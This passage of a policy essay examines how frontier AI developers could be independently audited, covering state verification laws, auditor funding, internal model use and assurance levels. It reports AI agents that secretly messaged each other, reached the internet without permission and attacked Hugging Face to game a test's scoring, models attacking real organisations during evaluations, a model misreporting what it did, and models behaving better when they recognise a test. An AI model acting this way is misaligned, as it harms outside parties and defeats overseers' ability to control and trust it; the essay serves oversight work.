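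Scholl thinks competition between independent verification organizations (IVOs) is the wrong foundation for safety testing. An IVO has little reason to go beyond the government's minimum when it could offer developers a faster, cheaper service. He adds that buyers of AI models, unlike buyers of buildings, may prefer a lenient inspector. Regulators could assign IVOs at random, as some people proposed for credit ratings, but in his view this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing.

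He is right that developers would no longer reward good testers, but a public body could, by giving more assignments to IVOs whose results were confirmed by repeat checks, much as the Gujarat regulator paid more for accurate readings. IVOs would then compete to satisfy that body instead of the developers.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, makes a similar objection to IVOs. It proposes making liability insurance compulsory. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a hazard would have to pay claims, whereas a lenient IVO keeps its fee. This is an improvement for moderate harms, but less so for very large ones, because an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit would pay the same for a $100 billion disaster as for a $1 billion one.

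Insurers would still need auditors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their business customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurers of frontier developers would have a similar problem. But an auditor working for the insurer would have less reason to please the developer.

### What the states have enacted

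Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's IVO bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, as the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* show. Legislators removed the most controversial part before they passed the bill, which may explain why the AI Frontiers essay mistakenly said it had failed.

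The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by their models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one in the Ohio bill (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Under the final law, which has neither provision, an audit is relevant to a court case but does not decide it.

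Under the final law, a state agency must publish criteria for IVOs by 2028 and set up procedures for suspending bad ones. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't remove the auditor's fear of losing next year's contract. Under AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, a reasonable fee is likewise not in itself a conflict of interest.

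Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) is closer to Ball's proposal. It creates a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five IVOs. Each applicant must define the risks it will cover, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure the results. A developer can use its verification as evidence only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked, and never against the state. It cannot use the verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

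The state can also remove an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the harm in question and this reveals a serious weakness in its methods. The section on the pilot does not specify who pays. IVOs must have policies to avoid conflicts of interest, but nothing prevents a developer from choosing among the five.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from January 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has rules on auditors'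 competence, checks for conflicts of interest and publication of their reports.

| | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses and pays? | What does a good result bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer may do both | Evidence that a court may consider |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 | The developer may do both | No special protection |
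| Connecticut pilot | No | The law does not assign either role | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | Compliance with the audit requirement |

None of these laws copies the main features of the Gujarat experiment, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

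### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

A state could keep most of its audit law and change only who appoints the auditor. In Illinois, for example, legislators could let a public agency assign auditors from a list of qualified bodies while developers continued to pay them. That would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. But the agency would need enough expertise to judge who was qualified, and politicians could pressure it to appoint friends or spare a favoured company.

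Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay assessors, so that individual developers no longer do either. It would also rotate the assessors after a set period. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that is between about $10 million and $50 million per company, so five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society.

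The plan takes inspiration from the first TÜV, an inspection association that more than 20 business owners founded after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. TÜV is now a family of testing bodies that also inspect cars. The plan's main weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum would help set up the fund. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and they could threaten to stop paying. A levy set by law would be safer.

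Auditors funded by charitable donations can avoid direct payment by developers. METR relies mainly on donations. As of 2025, it said it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free model access and computing credits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the funders of a new institute that promotes AI audits, founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. They include Fathom, several philanthropies, a company that insures AI risks, and current and former non-executive employees of AI developers.

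Donors can also have ties to developers. One of the institute's funders is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't mean that anyone has influenced the institute's work, but a charity should disclose such links just as an auditor should disclose fees. Donations are also unpredictable. Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small to support regular assessments of every developer, though donations have paid for much of the early work.

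Government assessors don't depend on clients' fees. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with taxpayers' money. A government can also handle classified information about weapons, which few private auditors could see. But its pay scales make it hard to compete with developers for staff, and ministers who want AI investment may not welcome a damning report. Clark and Hadfield doubted that governments could afford the necessary research. They pointed out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, against about $6 billion for America's entire National Science Foundation.

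If developers continue to choose their auditors, someone could at least inspect the auditors' work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms and can fine them. The same law restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. The board's inspectors still find many poor audits. In 2023 they judged that accountants had gathered too little evidence in nearly half of the audits examined, although the inspectors deliberately select many of the riskier ones.

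An AI overseer would have far fewer audits to inspect, and could repeat tests as well as read files. Oversight need not cost much compared with what developers spend. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that enrolling AI auditors and receiving complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the bill. Repeating a sample of the audits would cost more, but in Gujarat such checks were part of the package that made auditors more honest.

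## Dangerous conduct before anything is sold

Even an honest auditor can be powerless if a bad report has no consequences for the company. In product certification, the usual consequence is lost sales. A common objection to copying this approach for AI is that some hazards arise before anything is sold, while the company is training a model, testing it or using it for its own work. Customers cannot prevent those hazards by refusing to buy the finished product.

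### Conduct before sale in forests and factories

Certifiers already deal with conduct long before a sale. Forest auditors visit logging sites months before the wood reaches a shop. Factory auditors check that the fire exits open, which protects garment workers but doesn't affect the clothes they make.

For many years the FSC generally refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after November 1994. It has since moved the cut-off to the end of 2020, with conditions for owners who cleared land between the two dates. A rule like this gives owners a reason not to clear forest today, even though a new plantation may produce nothing to sell for 20 years.

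The penalty, however, depends on a sale, so the rule deters only owners who expect to sell wood to buyers who care about the label. Most tropical deforestation clears land for farming. A rancher who burns the trees has no timber for a furniture chain to refuse, so campaigners who want to influence him have to target his beef sales.

The objection is therefore wrong about what auditors can inspect, but partly right about penalties. Badly run forests and factories usually produce goods that buyers can refuse, whereas an AI company that keeps a model for its own use may have nothing comparable on the market.

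### How models differ inside the company

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how the same underlying model can pose different risks inside the company that developed it than outside. Customers usually get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters around it. The company's own researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request.

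An internal model may also have far more permissions than a public one. A public chatbot cannot change the developer's software, but an internal research system might be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. An employee who can edit its instructions could direct it towards something harmful, on purpose or by mistake.

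Outsiders also see much less of internal models. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors look for faults. None of this happens with an internal model, so regulators may not know the model exists.

Companies have reasons to use fewer safeguards internally. Employees are known to the company, unlike anonymous customers, and a researcher studying bioweapons filters needs a model without those filters. But these reasons mostly concern misuse by people, and they are less reassuring if the model itself does something nobody asked for.

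*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will keep some of their best systems in-house, perhaps for as long as the systems are in use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that does their work may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. The leading company could use it to extend its lead, and competitors would learn less about a system they could not buy. But training costs billions of dollars, and most developers need sales to pay for it.

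Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal systems, but more is known now. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had an internal-only model. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

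In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an internal research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, as the main cause of the incident that followed.

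METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which mainly covers the week of the attack on Hugging Face, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model working on a task. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

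No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later found that the scoring was simpler than the agents believed, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

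Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI (2026) also found that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, but reported no effect on its own customers' data. The incident did cause harm, though the harm was modest compared with what 700 cooperating agents might have done.

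The dates are more worrying:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first message for others during a training run |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, but the leaders of the response do not know about the messages |
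| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then, about eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first noticed the behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

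A certificate for OpenAI's products would have done little here. The company never intended to release the main model, so no customer could have refused to buy it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the protections that customers get, so even an accurate certificate for the product would have given no information about the version in the test. When OpenAI later repeated part of the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer.

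The attack also happened during a safety test. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and a certifier would ask for similar tests. Certification could therefore increase the amount of dangerous testing, unless the certifier also had rules for how to run the tests. Product testing carries less of this risk, because a fire in UL's laboratory normally doesn't spread outside it.

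OpenAI believes its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already used such monitoring for most of its internal coding agents, but not for this test. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. Still, the failure seems to have been preventable, so it is a reasonable item for an auditor's checklist.

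### Other incidents that year

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, the earliest from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers.

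These models could reach the internet because Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left access switched on. The models had been told they had no access, and they did not break out of their test environment. They mostly mistook real targets for part of the exercise, but the oldest of the three continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

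Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known about the incident, and no customer or journalist could have pressed Anthropic about it.

Dangerous behaviour can also appear during training, as it did when OpenAI's agents first messaged each other. In September, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company stopped the run and temporarily halted similar work.

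These cases show that internal models can harm outsiders before any sale, which in 2025 was still mostly a prediction. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they came to light after two companies searched their records, and other developers may have searched less.

### What stopping a release can prevent

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release on 28 September, after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

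The release check worked as intended. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would have worked for many people with less supervision than earlier models. The decision kept the model from those users. It also meant that OpenAI missed a launch close to its annual developer conference, which gave the company a commercial reason to fix the behaviour.

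But the check came after OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra and tested its ability to act on its own. If the model had attacked someone during those tests, cancelling the launch would not have undone the damage. Cancelling the launch also left OpenAI free to keep working on the model. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company planned to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models, and that OpenAI's pause in training did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

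Buyers have some indirect influence over how a developer handles an internal model, because they may later be offered a descendant of it. A certifier could borrow the chain of custody used for timber and make the developer list every model that helped to train, program or test a product. Customers could then refuse the product because of how the company had handled an earlier model. These records would be harder to keep than those for timber, though, since an internal model might contribute to thousands of small decisions and leave no trace in the finished product.

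Developers can also check a model much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on the original Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. By the time OpenAI released that model as GPT-6 Astra, it had added an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. A certifier could require a test like this, but testing a model requires running it, so even the earliest test needs a secure environment.

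### What the law requires for internal use

Legislators have noticed the problem, but some bills still rely on release to trigger their restrictions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would forbid companies to deploy a model that had not gone through a federal evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break its duty to take part in the programme for years without triggering the ban, as long as no one outside the company had access to the model.

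California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI go further. The Code gives companies that sign it a detailed way to comply with the EU AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use; the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026 |
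| Internal use | Covered explicitly | Covered explicitly | Probably covered, but untested |
| What the regulator regularly receives | A confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with a detailed report on each model the company places on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Depends on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

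The two state laws are nearly identical on internal use. A large developer's published framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review these assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether a week of testing with tens of thousands of agents would count.

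New York also requires large developers to register, so the regulator knows whom to ask for information, but registration doesn't show which models those developers have. California has no register, but it protects some employees who report dangers.

The European position depends on a legal argument. The AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal deployment. One of the Act's recitals (notes that help courts interpret it) also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, the detailed report should be due for many internal models too.

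But the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research models qualify, and a regulator could reply that a model that writes the next product's code is essential to that product. Kwon and Casper expect that, for models that stay inside the company, regulators will receive mainly the general framework. That seems the safer assumption until a court or the Commission settles the point.

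All three systems also let the company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. Each change may be trivial, but by March the model could be considerably more capable. Customers who build software on a released model want it to stay the same for a while, so developers give it a version number and change it in steps. An internal model can change continuously, so a certificate for it could be out of date within weeks.

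These rules probably would not have brought the Hugging Face attack to light sooner. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement a day after discovering it, well within every deadline in the table. The long delay was between May and July, when staff had seen the warning signs but had not understood them. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents passing notes in May would probably not have qualified. A duty to report near misses might have been more useful, provided the company recognised them.

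When Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, neither state law provided for independent checks of the companies' summaries. Illinois has since required annual audits of large developers starting in 2028, which could fill some of this gap if auditors examine internal use as closely as released products.

### One certificate for the whole company

A defender of certification can reply that the certificate should cover the whole organisation. An AI developer would then need a certificate for its training, testing and internal deployment before it could sell anything. If it mishandled a model it never meant to release, it could lose the right to sell its other models.

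Under its association policy, the FSC can already cut ties with an entire corporate group over serious misconduct in any part of it, including in forests that have no certificate. In 2013 it expelled the Danzer Group, a hardwood company, over violence against villagers near a logging operation that a subsidiary had run in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Danzer could no longer use the FSC label on any of its wood. The FSC readmitted the company the following year, after it met a set of conditions.

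An invented example shows why the threat could work for AI. Suppose a developer saves $200 million a year by not monitoring its internal tests. If the only penalty is that customers may refuse the model under test, the developer loses nothing, because that model is not for sale. If it would instead lose three months of sales on all its products, and with them $4 billion in profit, skipping the monitoring pays only if the chance of detection is below 5% a year.

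In the same example, a $4 billion penalty would not stop a developer that believed rushing its internal research would earn it $100 billion, even if detection were certain. The certifier might also hesitate to suspend products that hospitals and banks could depend on. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as blocking new models while old ones stay on sale, would be more believable.

The certificate would need to cover conduct as well as paperwork, unlike the audits Responsible Care added in 2005. OpenAI's response to the July attack includes some rules an auditor could check. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or in a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could check past alerts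 to see how long staff took to respond.

A certificate would also have to cover contractors. Anthropic's three incidents involved test environments from another company, so a certificate that covered only Anthropic's own computers would have missed part of the fault. Forest certifiers are used to this, since contractors do much of the logging and the forest manager is responsible for them.

Making the certificate a condition of every sale would normally require a law. Without a law, large customers could refuse to deal with any developer that lacked the certificate, but that would be harder for them than choosing a safer product. A bank, for example, might have to give up a model it considered perfectly safe because of what its developer had done with a different one. Government buyers would have a better reason than a bank to insist on the certificate.

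Even a compulsory certificate would not constrain a developer that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with a plan to release no product until it had built a superintelligent one. Investors can fund a company like that for years, and during that time a ban on sales would not reduce its income.

Permits are a better precedent for such a company. Stix and colleagues looked at how governments regulate dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that rules on risk assessment, disclosure and access often apply before a product reaches the market. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax, even if it doesn't plan to sell anything. A government could likewise require a permit to train or run the most capable models. It could still hire private auditors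 to inspect the developer, but the penalty for a bad report would be an order to stop the work.

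## What outsiders can check inside an AI company

Before a government orders an AI developer to stop work, its inspectors need evidence that something is wrong. The company creates and holds most of that evidence, and may refuse to show it. Forest auditors also rely on company records, but they can check those records against the forest.

### Stumps and logs

If a logging company cuts trees too close to a stream, the stumps remain for years, and an auditor can measure their distance from the water. Free satellite images show large clearings, although they often miss the removal of a few trees. People living nearby may have seen the lorries, and most of them don't work for the company. If the company leaves a logging site out of its paperwork, any of these sources could reveal it.

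An AI auditor has a rough equivalent for each:

| Evidence in a forest | Nearest equivalent in an AI company | Main weakness of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to logging sites | Tests of the company's models | The company may offer only some versions |
| Stumps | Logs of training runs and of what AI agents did | The company decides what to record and keep |
| Satellite images | Records of how the company used its computing power | Only the company and its cloud providers hold them |
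| The management plan | Minutes of meetings and internal risk assessments | Staff may have written them with an auditor in mind |
| Workers and neighbours | Interviews with staff | Staff can lose their jobs, and few outsiders see anything |

Satellites can photograph a data centre too, but the picture doesn't show which model the computers inside are training.

With full access, an AI auditor could learn more than a forest auditor, who sees a sample of sites on a few days a year. Complete logs would include every command an agent ran. The evidence often exists, but the company controls it and could delete it more easily than a forest owner could remove a hillside of stumps.

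Partial access can also mislead a careful auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. She might test the best-guarded product and never hear about a riskier internal model. She might certify a product based on Monday's test, even though engineers loosen a filter on Thursday. Or she might find that the public service is very secure, while thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded research server. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

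### What the auditor is trying to find out

Suppose a developer announces that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. An auditor could check whether this is true by comparing a list of agents with the monitoring logs. She could also check whether the developer follows its safety framework, which might require someone to review each serious alert within an hour. Or she could assess whether the framework is adequate, in this case whether an hour is fast enough to stop an agent from doing serious damage.

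These checks can have different results. A company's claim may be true and its staff may meet every deadline, yet an agent could still do its damage in ten minutes. Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) have already debated and agreed on what is adequate, and the auditor applies their standard. An AI company writes its own framework, so it may have a perfect compliance record only because its rules are easy to follow.

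*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It leaves the question of whether the framework is adequate to a separate review. The paper recommends turning loose promises into specific controls. For example, a promise to restrict access to a model could become a rule that a named manager approves each request and reviews the list of approved staff every three months, both of which a reviewer can check.

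Proposed versions of the review vary in ambition. In the least demanding one, a large accounting firm reads published documents and organisation charts. The company announces that a review took place, but doesn't delay any work if the firm finds a fault. Such a review could easily repeat the weakness of Responsible Care's later audits, which certified management systems without any detectable effect on pollution. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine monitoring systems and code. The company publishes a summary and postpones certain work until it complies in the most important areas.

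Besides the fee, outside reviews carry security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving an outside party at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. An AI reviewer who learns where a company's security is weak could leak that information or store it carelessly. But reviewers can also find weaknesses before a thief does, and companies can limit the risk by having reviewers read the most sensitive files on site and recording which files they open.

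### When cheating pays

How much a weak audit matters depends on the penalty behind it. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating

The detection probability is the chance that an audit uncovers cheating. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a developer $10 million a year, and that an auditor examines this safeguard in half of all years. If she detects cheating 80% of the time, the developer has a 40% chance of getting caught each year, so the penalty must exceed $25 million to deter cheating. If she detects it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 2.5%, and the penalty must exceed $400 million.

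California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small in either case, unless the state proved many violations or the bad publicity cost the company far more than the fine. Raising the fine only helps up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a judge might reasonably hesitate to impose $400 million for what could have been an honest mistake.

Repeated audits can make up for some of the weakness. A 5% chance of detection each year becomes about a 40% chance over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only if each audit's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the company never lets auditors see its internal models, every audit will miss them.

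The formula also assumes that the company cheats on purpose. When OpenAI's staff noticed agents passing messages in May 2026, they seem to have misjudged what it meant, and a larger fine wouldn't have corrected a mistake they didn't know they were making. An outsider might have helped by asking more questions. Detection is therefore worth paying for even at companies that intend to keep their promises.

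### What companies disclose

Public evidence alone gives a poor idea of whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied eight commitments that companies began signing in 2023. These included testing by outsiders, public reporting and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

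The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. News reports, leaks and outsiders' analyses didn't count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

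The 16 companies scored an average of 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. The three indicators were the company's cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

The 17% shows that a member of the public could confirm very little, just as a forest auditor could confirm little by only reading companies' websites. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may sensibly keep the details from thieves. Some signatories barely develop models, and others, such as Meta, had already publicly released many of their model weights.

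Later evidence has come from further inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the developer used and monitored AI. This let METR judge risks that Wang and colleagues could not see. But the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers had to trust METR about the information it left out.

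Courts may reveal more because they can order a company to hand over documents, which METR cannot do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may have good answers to many of these allegations.

### Four levels of assurance

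Readers of an audit report need to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
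| 2. Moderate | Months | Important systems, samples of logs, computing records, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and careful fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the chips themselves, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

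Audits at the lower two levels are better at catching carelessness than lies. At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what she can't see. At level 2, she repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she received is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits.

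In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A level 3 auditor should be able to say that the company has done no large training runs without her knowledge. She has to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, because a hidden run could use any chips missing from the records. She also needs records that the company can't quietly rewrite. One approach is a cryptographic "proof of training", which ties a finished model to the computing work that produced it, but such tools weren't ready for use across a whole company.

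At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. They would need to know that the chips' reports are accurate, which could mean taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

The obstacle was partly organisational. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors who work on long engagements and are paid by someone other than the company, but the field had no accreditation programme. The paper's guess was that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

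Cost alone need not prevent these audits. By the paper's rough estimates, a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs about $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a company that spends billions on training.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls properly in the laboratory, but on the road some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had tested the cars repeatedly without noticing. The cheating began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

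An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but an AI developer may have no such intention, and the results may mislead its staff as much as they mislead the auditor.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of distant goals. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is less likely to be part of a long deception, but it may still be a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

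The remedy, as with the road test, is for auditors to look at what models did during real internal use, when no one had set up a test. The models' written reasoning may also show whether they treated a task as a possible test. Both kinds of evidence are in the company's own logs, so an auditor who receives only a finished model won't have them.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot from such records, but that the work can quickly become unmanageable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered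 considerably less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

Even so, they gave the public a much fuller account of how the agents cooperated. Six days were enough to examine one known incident, but would not be nearly enough to find out whether there had been others.

Ordinary tests before a release can be just as hurried. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

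Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it isn't neutral, but the incident supports its case.

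In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to take in independent evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic chose evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to companies, which is a conflict of interest. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it (CNBC, 2026).

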